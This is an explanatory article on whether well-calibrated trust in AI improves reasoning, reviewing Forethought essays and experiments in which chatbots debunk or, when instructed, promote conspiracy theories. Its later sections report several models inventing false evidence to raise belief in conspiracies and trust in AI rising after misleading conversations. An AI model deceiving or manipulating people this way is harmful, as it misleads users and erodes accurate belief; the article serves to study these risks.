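# AI for epistemics: the view that well-placed trust in AI could improve reasoning

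## What does the AI-for-epistemics view claim?

AI researchers use "epistemics" to mean how people and institutions form, check and revise beliefs, including how a newspaper checks facts and how a voter chooses whom to believe. AI for epistemics is work to make AI systems give more accurate answers and to build AI tools that help people find out what is true. The researcher Lukas Finnveden and the research group Forethought have made the general case for this work since 2024. They argue that AI could help people reason much better, and that part of the gain depends on people trusting AI where it deserves trust. In the best-known relevant experiment, a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories.

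Trust matters here because no one has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on the word of scientists, journalists and other experts, as Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026). Many people now put questions about these subjects to large language models, AI systems that learn from text and answer in ordinary language. The paper's position is close to Forethought's: well-calibrated AI could improve both individual and collective judgment, and poorly aligned AI could weaken people's own reasoning.

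### Trust that follows reliability

Well-placed trust means relying on a source as much as its reliability on the question at hand warrants. Over-trust means relying on AI more than that, and under-trust, or unwarranted distrust, means relying on it less.

Engineers worked with these ideas long before language models. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines overtrust as trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and distrust as trust that falls short of them. In one of its examples of overtrust, the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control even as it crashed the plane. In another, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. As an example of distrust, the paper describes operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost some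 of the potential benefit.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill makes the same point about people and institutions. Her *What makes a Good Auditor?* compares savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff with parents who refused the MMR vaccine and so exposed children to measles. Her *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* concludes that the sensible aim is to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the untrustworthy, rather than to increase trust in general.

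These two aims can be far apart, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a person faces 200 yes-or-no questions, 100 about chemistry and 100 about the person's home town. On the chemistry questions, the AI gets 80 right and the person alone gets 60. On the home town questions, the AI gets 50 right and the person alone gets 70.

| What the person does | Chemistry | Home town | Total right |
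|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| Always follows the AI | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Follows it only on chemistry | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Follows it only on the home town | 60 | 50 | 110 |

Someone who always ignores the AI under-trusts it on chemistry and gets 20 fewer answers right than they would with well-placed trust. Someone who always follows it over-trusts it on the home town and also gets 20 fewer right. If a person follows the AI on a randomly chosen share *p* of the chemistry questions and a share *q* of the home-town questions, their expected score is 130 + 20(*p* − *q*). Someone with a single overall level of trust has *p* equal to *q*, so their expected score is 130 whatever that level is. The expected score rises above 130 only if the person follows the AI more often on chemistry than on the home town.

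The exact cancellation results from the chosen numbers. With a better AI, trusting it more on every question would raise the score, but by less than selective trust would. Lee and See describe such selective trust by its resolution, which is how finely it distinguishes levels of capability, and its functional specificity, which is how far it attaches to particular functions of a system. An overall accuracy score would not help the person in the example, since the AI and the person both get 65 percent. The example also leaves out the hard part, because the person already knows which kind of question is which and who does better on each.

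### Finnveden's benefits and dangers

In *Project ideas* (January 2024), Finnveden considers a future in which AI transforms society within about ten years. Finnveden sees three ways AI could help people learn and agree on what is true.

- **Justified confidence in motives.** People could become far more confident that an AI system seeks the truth and reports it honestly than they can usually be about another human. In some cases this would take significant progress on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.
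- **Cheap and thorough investigation.** Society can sometimes converge on an answer when the evidence is overwhelming. If skilled intellectual labor became very cheap, AI could produce evidence of that strength on much harder questions.
- **Tests on unseen questions.** Nobody can make a human expert forget last year's news. A developer can control what an AI system has seen, ask it about events it has no record of, and count the right answers.

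The view depends heavily on these tests. If a system keeps getting unseen questions right, that is evidence that it reports honestly and that its investigations lead toward the truth. It also gives people a measure of reliability on which to base their trust. But much of philosophy has no agreed answers to score against, so systems can't be tested there in the same way. Finnveden hopes that methods which work on questions with known answers will also work there, but the lack of agreed answers makes that hard to test.

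Finnveden also describes three dangers. First, AI could become much better than any human at persuasion, partly because it could learn from conversations with people all over the world. Beliefs might then depend less on the truth and more on what the AI's controllers want. Second, people will probably use AI assistants to filter what they read, and some may ask to be shielded from views they find reprehensible. A few of those views may be correct, and these people might never change their minds. Third, groups have so far needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence. If they can hand all their decisions to AI, their own reasoning could decay without any loss of power. Finnveden is unsure how much this incentive to be accurate has mattered in the past, but finds it hard to rule out.

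People rely on AI both when an assistant filters information for them and when they hand a decision over to it, so trust in AI can contribute to these dangers as well as to the benefits.

Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, August 2024) divides the practical work into two lines, one of which is to raise AI's epistemic abilities relative to its other abilities. He wants AI to get better at understanding and predicting the world faster than it gets better at building new technologies, because he fears that new technologies will cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands. He thinks understanding and building can advance at different speeds, since builders usually get quick feedback from experiments, while a policy analyst has to weigh messy evidence and correct for political bias. One project he favors is to have AI systems write many forecasting questions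 and later look up the answers, which would supply material for training and testing. He also wants AI to be better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones (asymmetric persuasion).

The other line of work is to spread what AI finds out and to get people to trust it appropriately. His examples include an independent organization that measures how truthful popular AI systems are, and good laws on how AI may communicate. He gives this line much less space, which he says reflects how the essay came about, not a view that it matters less.

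### The argument from wasted potential

Finnveden's reason for caring about trust runs through both essays, although he never lays it out in steps. In numbered form it comes to this:

1. Many catastrophes would be "unforced errors", mistakes by people who do not want the outcome and would avoid it if they were well informed.
2. AI advice could inform those people in time.
3. Advice that people do not believe changes nothing.
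4. So warranted trust is part of the benefit of good AI advice, and distrust without good reason wastes that part.

Premise 1 is Finnveden's judgment. He thinks that the vast majority of powerful people do not want an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, and that many of them underestimate the risk. He takes a similar view of human extinction. He says his own probability of takeover would more than halve if he thought people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. He gives no starting figure and no model behind this estimate.

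That estimate is for a world in which people hold good beliefs, wherever they got them, so it does not measure what AI advice would achieve. Leaders who judge this risk well would probably be competent in other ways too, which may account for some of the drop. Finnveden also names another cause of takeover, a race between rivals who see takeover as worse than losing the race, but only by about as much as losing is worse than winning.

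Premise 2 is empirical and depends partly on timing. Finnveden says it is unclear whether AI will be able to analyze such problems before it can cause them, since creating a dangerous technology may offer better feedback than working out what to do about it. In 2026, a reader raised this worry in the comments on *AI for epistemics*, the LessWrong forum's copy of a later Forethought essay. The reader wrote that AI was making leaps in mathematics and coding, where feedback is fast and easy to get, but could not give a trustworthy verdict on a paper in an unfamiliar field. This is one person's experience, but the argument depends on AI being good at this kind of question.

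Asking an AI whether AI is dangerous is also somewhat circular. Finnveden acknowledges this and accepts that worry about misalignment should lower trust in the advice. He still thinks the advice could help, for instance if developers had aligned the current systems but were worried about more capable future ones, or if people could spot-check the answers.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and probably too strong as it stands. It fits advice that people must take on authority, but a reader who can check an AI's argument step by step needs much less trust in the AI. The more people can verify for themselves, the less the benefit depends on trust. It also matters who these people are. Finnveden cares most about frontier AI companies and governments, so a few well-informed skeptics in influential positions there might matter more than broad public opinion.

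The argument also applies in reverse, because people who believe false advice make errors they would otherwise have avoided. It therefore supports caution as much as trust until one knows how reliable the AI is on the question at hand.

### Bottlenecks and feedback loops

*AI for AI for Epistemics*, published by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden at Forethought in April 2026, gives trust a larger role. It argues that in 2024 the main obstacle to useful epistemic tools was the quality of the underlying models. By 2026 many such tools could probably have run on existing models, but they needed people to build them. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden expect that obstacle to shrink too as AI takes over more of research and engineering. Three others would then matter more: compute, the computing power that automated research uses; adoption and trust, because a very good tool does not help if nobody uses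 it; and ground truth, a known correct answer against which to score a system.

The mix varies with the task. Forecasts can be checked against what happens, so a good forecasting tool can build a track record that anyone can read. People are poor judges of whether an AI has clarified a concept or merely left them satisfied, so a developer who trains on their approval may end up with a persuasive system instead of a truthful one. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden worry partly that people will adopt tools for clarifying concepts too easily. A lack of ground truth makes a tool harder to improve and leaves its users with little to base their trust on.

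Eleven days later, Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar published a companion essay for Forethought on how good or bad epistemics can reinforce themselves. People find it easier to recognize what would improve their reasoning when they already have good information and reasoning tools, and harder when they have bad ones, particularly if someone is working to keep things that way. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar cite the Scientific Revolution as an upward spiral, and cults that cut members off from skeptical relatives as a downward one. AI adds its own feedback loops. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so errors can carry over, and the behavior of early systems shapes what users expect and what the market will reward.

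Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar concede that several forces push back, and give reasons why AI may weaken most of them:

- **Effort.** Distorting what a society believes takes willing helpers, and the worse the distortion, the more opposition it provokes. Improvement takes effort too, and people relax when things are going well. Automated labor could make it cheap to keep pushing in either direction.
- **Adaptation.** Liars grow subtler as checking improves, and people who lose trust invent new ways to establish the truth. They do so at human speed, and AI may change the environment faster.
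- **A floor.** People are not infinitely suggestible, and facts or foreign sources limit how wrong they can get. AI could make both harder to reach.
- **A ceiling.** Complexity and plain uncertainty limit how good epistemics can become. The authors think there is a lot of room below that limit, and that AI may help people handle more complexity.

The essay concludes that epistemics could well become much better or much worse than at any time in the past. Its evidence is a few historical examples. Cheap AI labor is available to people who check claims as well as to people who spread false ones. A runaway loop would require spreading false claims to get cheaper faster than correcting them does, and the essay measures neither.

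### Does anyone rank the two errors?

None of these authors ranks under-trust as the greater danger. In his January essay, Finnveden leaves open whether people will by default trust AI about the right amount or too much, and he urges readers not to blindly believe or dismiss surprising AI statements. In August he names insufficient and excessive trust side by side. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar also mention both, but describe only the forms excessive trust could take. The two biggest risks that Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden see in rapid progress on epistemic tools both involve misplaced trust. Tools could mislead their users undetected, and undeserved trust could sustain itself. The dangers that Marchal and colleagues describe likewise come mostly from relying too much on AI or relying on faulty AI.

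The claim that distrust wastes much of AI's promise follows from the numbered argument only if people distrust reliable AI. In January 2024 Finnveden treated whether they do as an open question, and proposed interviewing government staff, AI researchers and ordinary Democrats and Republicans about which AI systems they would trust, and on what evidence.

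## Did conversations with GPT-4 reduce conspiracy beliefs, and why?

The argument from wasted potential assumes that accurate advice from an AI can change people's minds. Conspiracy theories are a hard test of that assumption. Psychologists have often explained belief in them by needs, such as a wish for control or for feeling unique, which would mean that facts do little to change it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, September 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand proposed and tested a more hopeful explanation, that earlier corrections had failed because they were generic, while each believer has particular evidence in mind. A large language model has enough information to answer that evidence.

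### The 2024 experiments

Costello and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 2,190 American believers and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Every participant went through the same steps:

1. They described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, and their evidence for it.
2. The AI restated the theory in one sentence.
3. They gave a belief rating, which is their confidence that the statement is true, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analyzed only people who gave at least 50.
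4. A random draw sent about 60 percent of them into a debunking conversation, in which the AI argued against the theory for three rounds. The others talked with the AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs.
5. They rated the same statement again.

The conversation took 8.4 minutes on average. The AI received each person's reasons and rating at the start, along with instructions to be very persuasive. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

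In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group, and in the second it fell 12.3 points more. The study's headline figure, a fall of about 20 percent, is relative to the starting rating, so a believer who began at 80 ended near 64 on average. Most people still leaned toward believing their theory afterward. In the first experiment, 27.4 percent of the debunking group ended below 50, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, but that estimate is very uncertain.

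The researchers followed up with the first experiment's participants after ten days and two months, and found no significant rebound in belief. Just under a third had dropped out by two months, but the dropouts from the debunking group had started with about the same beliefs as those who stayed. The conversations also weakened belief in theories that nobody had discussed. Average belief in a set of 15 well-known conspiracy theories fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Two months later, the debunking group's average was still 2.5 points below where it had started.

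The evidence on behavior is weaker. People became more willing to unfollow accounts that promote their theory, but this was only a stated intention. The researchers also tried to measure an action by asking each person to sign a petition against their theory, written by GPT-4 Turbo. But human reviewers found that only about half of a sample of these petitions opposed the theory, so the researchers dropped the measure.

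A fall in belief is an improvement only if the AI was right. A professional fact-checker checked 128 of its claims from conversations on 11 kinds of theory and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. Only 1.2 percent of participants had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control program. Their belief did not fall significantly, and this result differed significantly from the result for other theories. But the estimate for this small group ranged from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise, so it is weak evidence that the AI does not weaken true beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* that an AI with the opposite instructions can also argue people into conspiracy theories.

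The exact figures from 2024 may still change. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* summarizes a warning that *Science* attached to the paper in 2026. The researchers' analysis code had not applied the screening rules as the manuscript described, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The journal was still evaluating that analysis when it issued the warning. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Later published studies, with new participants and other models, also found substantial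 effects.

### Four possible explanations

Even if the effect is real, it could have several causes:

- **Evidence.** The AI gave people good reasons to doubt the theory, aimed at the points that had convinced them.
- **Deference to the source.** People may see an AI as neutral and well informed, and accept what it tells them for that reason.
- **The conversational format.** A patient exchange with no one to lose face in front of may make people less defensive. Or the AI's long answers may wear them down.
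- **Measurement.** The statement that people rated often included their own evidence. Suppose someone rates the statement "NASA faked the moon landing, as the waving flag shows" and then learns that a rod held the flag out. They might lower their rating and still believe that NASA faked the landing.

Which explanation is right affects how much the benefit depends on trust in AI. If people changed their minds because they deferred to GPT-4, the benefit would shrink as trust in AI fell, but if the evidence persuaded them, even people who are wary of AI could benefit.

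### Removing one cause at a time

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations in two new experiments with 2,193 believers. The first used GPT-4 and compared the standard debunking conversation with seven variants, each changing one feature.

| Version | What it tests | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | | 10.9 |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoning | Evidence | 3.8 |
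| AI informs and does not try to persuade | Persuasive intent | 11.6 |
| AI gives answers about half as long | Volume of text | 13.8 |
| Participants hear in advance that the AI will try to change their minds | Apparent neutrality | 9.1 |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | Friendly setting | 11.9 |
| Rated statement leaves out the person's own evidence | Measurement | 13.3 |
| First rating comes before the person sets out the evidence in detail | Measurement | 10.3 |

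Only the version without facts or reasoning did clearly worse than the standard one. In that version the AI still told people their theory was false, but it then used stories, analogies and appeals to feelings. In 91 percent of its opening messages it asked the person to think of those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Because the instruction both removed facts and added emotional appeals, the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of facts. It does show that a fluent, sympathetic AI that contradicts people reduces their belief much less when it offers no reasons.

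The other comparisons in the table could reliably detect only differences of about 6 to 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. Announcing the AI's aim, for example, might have done anything from weakening the effect by 6 points to strengthening it by 2. Apparent neutrality, friendliness or length is therefore unlikely to account for most of the effect, but any of them could account for a few points.

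The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and added a control group that talked about something else. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 in the control group. The control group matters because people who give an extreme rating often give a more moderate one the next time anyway. Other participants read a single message that the AI had written for them and could not reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points. After subtracting the control group's change, the message had about 79 percent of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58 to 101 percent. So the back-and-forth may help somewhat, but most of the effect occurs without it.

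Costello and colleagues also had AI models classify what the AI had written in the first experiment. Messages with more evidence and references to sources were associated with larger drops in belief, while rapport and storytelling had no clear association. These are correlations, but they agree with the experimental result. Participants who had changed their minds also mostly credited the AI's facts and logic.

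Accepting evidence can also require some trust. Readers can judge for themselves the AI's argument that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret for over 50 years. But the AI also cited the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for the claim that some steel had reached 1,000°C, and anyone who doesn't look this up has to trust that the AI reported the institute correctly. Participants had no fact-checker, so part of the effect probably came from their willingness to accept the AI's factual claims.

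The results describe a selected group. The analysis covers 1,290 of the nearly 4,000 people who entered the first experiment and 903 of the 2,082 who entered the second. Much of this screening was necessary, since many people named no conspiracy theory. But the participants were Americans who take online surveys for pay, they were more educated and less religious than the country as a whole, and the most committed believers may be missing. The conversations made many believers less sure and turned a minority into doubters. Among those whose belief started above 50 on the 100-point scale, 16.5 percent fell below 50 after the standard conversation in the first experiment, and 23.1 percent did in the second.

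### Antisemitic theories and the role of reflection

Some conspiracy theories are closely tied to prejudice, which might make facts less likely to change believers' minds. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues including Costello, Pennycook and Rand, tested this with 1,224 American believers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Belief fell 13.1 points more after a debunking conversation than after one about working from home, which is close to the 2024 results. The effect was smaller among people who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories.

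A third group only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterarguments. The debunking conversation reduced belief by 9.3 points more than this statement did, so the statement alone reduced it by only about 4. This is also some evidence against the worry that participants lowered their ratings to please the researchers, because the statement made the researchers' view just as obvious but had much less effect.

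Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49 percent of the effect remained after about five weeks, a smaller share than in 2024. Most of the decline came from the control group, whose belief fell over that period. The debunking group's average fell from 82 to 67, then rose only to 70.

Another objection is that people might soften their views simply because a study makes them think. An article on the website Brewminate describes research in which belief fell after people reflected on it, with or without a chatbot. Reflection does not explain the results above, because the control groups also had to write out their theories and evidence, and their ratings barely moved. The article also warns that the believers who cause the most trouble may be immune to such methods. This is harder to dismiss, because none of these studies recruited people through conspiracy groups or events.

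In the newest extension of this work, researchers at Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon have shown that chatbots can counter conspiracy theories about recent events while the theories are still emerging, according to *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026).

### When people think the AI is human

Another way to test for deference is to change whether people believe they are talking to an AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. All of them talked to GPT-4o, which argued against a conspiracy theory or some other poorly supported belief, such as a pseudoscientific one. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5, with no significant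 difference between the two groups. In the expert group, 45 percent later wrote something that showed they thought they had talked to a human, and 21 percent suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

An independent team at Radboud University and the University of Erfurt found that an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs more when people thought it was human, the opposite of what the team had predicted. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 people in the US and UK, targeting those with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. The participants discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. When they knew it was an AI, their belief fell 7.9 points more than the control group's. When they thought it was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, their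 belief fell 13.8 points more than the control group's. They also saw the supposed human as more neutral than the AI.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots, especially about health, though they did not test this. Their result has weaknesses. They excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, which may have left the more gullible ones in that group. In both groups, a second copy of the model rewrote the messages to sound human, and that style may have seemed odd from a declared AI.

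Both experiments count against the idea that people changed their minds out of deference to a neutral machine. The second also comes close to measuring under-trust. Both groups talked to the same system, working from the same instructions, but the effect was about 43 percent smaller in the group that saw the AI label. If the AI's claims were accurate, those participants benefited less because they knew the claims came from an AI.

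### How much trust in AI mattered

Before the conversation, participants in both 2024 experiments and in the second experiment of *Just the Facts* rated their general trust in new AI technologies from 1 to 7. Costello and colleagues pooled these data from 2,594 people and found that each extra point of trust was associated with about 2.1 more points of belief change. Among people with low trust, one standard deviation below the average, beliefs still changed by 10.7 points more than in the control group.

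The paper concludes that trust in AI may help modestly but is not necessary. How much it matters depends on which people are compared. If the relationship is linear, the effect would differ by about 13 points between people at opposite ends of the trust scale, which is roughly as large as the average effect. Trust was also not randomly assigned, so people who trust AI may differ in other ways that make them easier to persuade. In the 2024 data, people who trusted institutions more also changed their minds more.

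DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, avoided that problem by creating distrust in randomly chosen participants. All 2,144 participants were Americans who held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and discussed it with GPT-4.1. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. The warning reduced the conversation's effect on the misconception by 28 percent, with a plausible range from 16 to 40 percent. Those who read it wrote more and argued more, so they seem to have resisted the AI's case rather than ignoring it.

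In these experiments, distrust weakened the effect of a conversation but left most of it in place. However, all the participants had a conversation because a paid study gave them one. None of the studies tested whether distrust keeps people from starting one, and Costello and colleagues think it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot. The closest evidence is that DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning also made people somewhat less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. This is only a stated intention, but it points to a possible drawback of distrust that belief ratings taken after a conversation cannot measure.

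## Does AI move people toward the truth in general?

In the debunking experiments, researchers told the AI to argue for the accurate side. Someone else could tell the same AI to argue for the other side. Asymmetric persuasion, the advantage for true claims that Finnveden hopes for, would limit the damage. But it may not arise by itself because, as he notes in his August 2024 essay for Forethought, it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true.

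The optimistic case needs AI to be more persuasive when it argues for the truth than when it argues against it. Suppose AI argues for the truth in a share *s* of conversations, and each of these moves belief *T* points toward the truth. Each of the rest moves belief *F* points away. The average movement toward the truth is *sT* − (1 − *s*)*F*, which is positive only if *s* is greater than *F*/(*T* + *F*). If AI is equally persuasive in both directions, it helps only when it argues for the truth in more than half of conversations. If it is twice as persuasive when arguing for the truth, more than a third is enough.

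In 2024, Finnveden cited one test in which the models of the time seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. Later experiments are less encouraging.

### The same AI on both sides

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion in both directions in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, an expanded version of their paper on arguing people into conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. A random draw then decided whether the AI would argue for or against it. The researchers chose unsure people because committed believers and skeptics differ in many other ways, which would have made the comparison less reliable. Fact-checking software rated 91 percent of the theories false and only 2 percent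 true, so a rise in belief was nearly always a move away from the truth.

The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first two, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Rise in belief when promoting (points) | Fall in belief when debunking (points) | False claims when promoting | Break-even share *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
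| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 53% |
| Standard | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 48% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 29% |

The last column applies the formula above to the measured effects. In the first two experiments, the two effects did not differ significantly, so the break-even share is close to half. OpenAI's safeguards made no visible difference either. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of the conversations where it was told to, the same rate as the model without safeguards.

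Debunking had one advantage over promotion that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7 percent that far. Promotion made many people think there might be some truth to their theory, while debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon theirs.

Corrections also worked. After the first experiment's promoting conversations, a second AI rebutted the false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But participants received the correction immediately, and only after reading that the first AI might have used false or fabricated information. People misled by an AI outside a study will rarely get that warning.

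### What an instruction to be accurate can do

In the third experiment, telling the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the effect of promotion by about two-thirds and left debunking roughly as strong as before. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15 percent of promoting conversations in which the AI never argued for the theory as instructed. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, in which the AI often began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When the AI did argue for the theory, its effect was still only 64 percent of the standard model's.

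Because of that remaining effect, fact-checking is unlikely to solve the problem on its own. An AI can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out context. Even in the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations in the first two experiments, belief rose by more than 10 points. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would have found little to object to in many of those conversations.

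A person who wants to mislead others will leave the instruction out, so the restraint has to be built into the model. The fourth experiment tested whether four of the most advanced models at the time had this restraint. Each of the 1,272 participants talked to one of these models, which had its normal safeguards on and had permission to invent evidence.

| Model, told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
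|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of these conversations and declined to take part in another 15.6 percent. So a developer can build a capable model that mostly refuses to promote conspiracy theories, but three of the four developers had not done so. Claude's claims were false about half as often as Grok's and Gemini's, but it raised belief at least as much. This is another sign that a model can raise belief without lying heavily, though the models differ in many other ways.

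The fourth experiment also asked people to write a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to post it. The truth had a large advantage on this measure. After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. When Claude, Grok or Gemini promoted the theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by only 4 to 9 points, and no increase was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing false content can hurt their reputation. The experiment measured only intentions, since nobody published anything, but if real posts follow the same pattern, false beliefs picked up from an AI would spread less than the belief ratings suggest.

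### Trust rose after misleading conversations

Participants rated their general trust in AI technologies like ChatGPT from 1 to 7 before and after the conversation. In the first experiment, trust rose by 0.52 points among people the AI had argued toward a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 among people it had argued out of one. The gap was similar in size in the second experiment but fell just short of statistical significance.

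This difference is small, but the argument depends only on trust having risen after conversations in which about a quarter of the AI's relevant claims were false. Participants gave these ratings before they learned that the AI might have misled them, and nothing in the conversation seems to have warned them. They rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's, 4.1 against 3.8 out of 5, and judged the two about equally unbiased. This is probably because people had picked theories they half believed, so the promoting AI agreed with them and the debunking AI challenged them. How much people trust an AI after a conversation is therefore a poor guide to its reliability, and may partly reflect whether it agreed with them.

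When Costello and colleagues pooled the four experiments, they found that people who already trusted AI more also moved further in whichever direction the AI pushed. Each standard deviation of extra trust was associated with a 5.4-point wider gap between the effects of promotion and debunking. People who used AI often moved less, by 4.2 points. These are again only correlations, but they suggest that trust modestly helps debunking and also increases the harm when the AI is wrong.

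Evidence from political arguments points the same way. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, fact-checked what AI and human persuaders told people about British policy issues. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

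### When people ask their own questions

In all of these experiments, the researchers gave the AI a position to defend. People who consult a chatbot usually have a question of their own, and the chatbot usually hasn't been told to persuade them. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports on randomized trials of this more ordinary use, conducted at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with 2,858 people in total.

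In the main trial, 1,147 UK residents rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or an internet search engine, and rated the statements again. Research raised belief in the true statements and lowered belief in the false ones, by nearly the same amount with either tool. On the researchers' scale, the effect of doing research was 0.26, and using AI instead of search added 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The trial therefore found no sign of a difference, but AI could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective.

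The result matters for the argument from wasted potential, because how much people lose by avoiding AI depends on what they do instead. Participants who used search were not measurably less accurate than chatbot users, though their research took longer, averaging 19.8 minutes compared with 17.9. Someone who avoids AI and looks nothing up would lose more, and so would someone whose question a search engine handles badly. The models are also old by now, and a current one might do better. Still, people who distrust AI don't necessarily end up knowing less, and on widely discussed political topics they have good substitutes.

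A further trial with 1,711 people tested GPT-4o with instructions either to flatter users by supporting their existing views or to argue for a randomly chosen view. Neither instruction led people to different factual beliefs than the ordinary model did. Differences between the tasks may explain why the conspiracy experiments found large effects and this trial did not. Participants in this trial had a research assignment and directed the conversation with their own questions, and the ratings covered specific factual statements rather than the opinion the AI was defending. This may have left the AI less room to steer them.

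### Do chatbots pull opinion toward experts?

Search may be the wrong comparison if chatbots mostly replace time on social media. In *Pro-social media*, the writer Dylan Matthews distinguishes diverging media, which multiply the versions of reality people encounter, from converging media, which bring those versions closer together. The printing press and social media are diverging. American television news from the 1950s to the 1990s was converging, since three networks competed for one national audience. Matthews thinks chatbots are converging too, because companies train them on very similar text and they give roughly the same answer to everyone who asks a plain question.

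Matthews's main example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. After an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed a driver, Renee Good, users of Musk's platform X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, which annoyed many conservatives in the discussion. Matthews says Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

The philosopher Dan Williams goes further in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026), arguing that chatbots converge on expert opinion. Roper (2026) quotes his reasons in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* AI companies hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence, so they have little reason to produce partisan or false answers, which also put them at risk of lawsuits and a bad reputation. Williams adds that a chatbot can address a person's particular doubts tirelessly and politely,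 whereas human experts often seem condescending. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he calls the argument highly speculative, expects the effect to be marginal, and thinks that politics and policy matter more.

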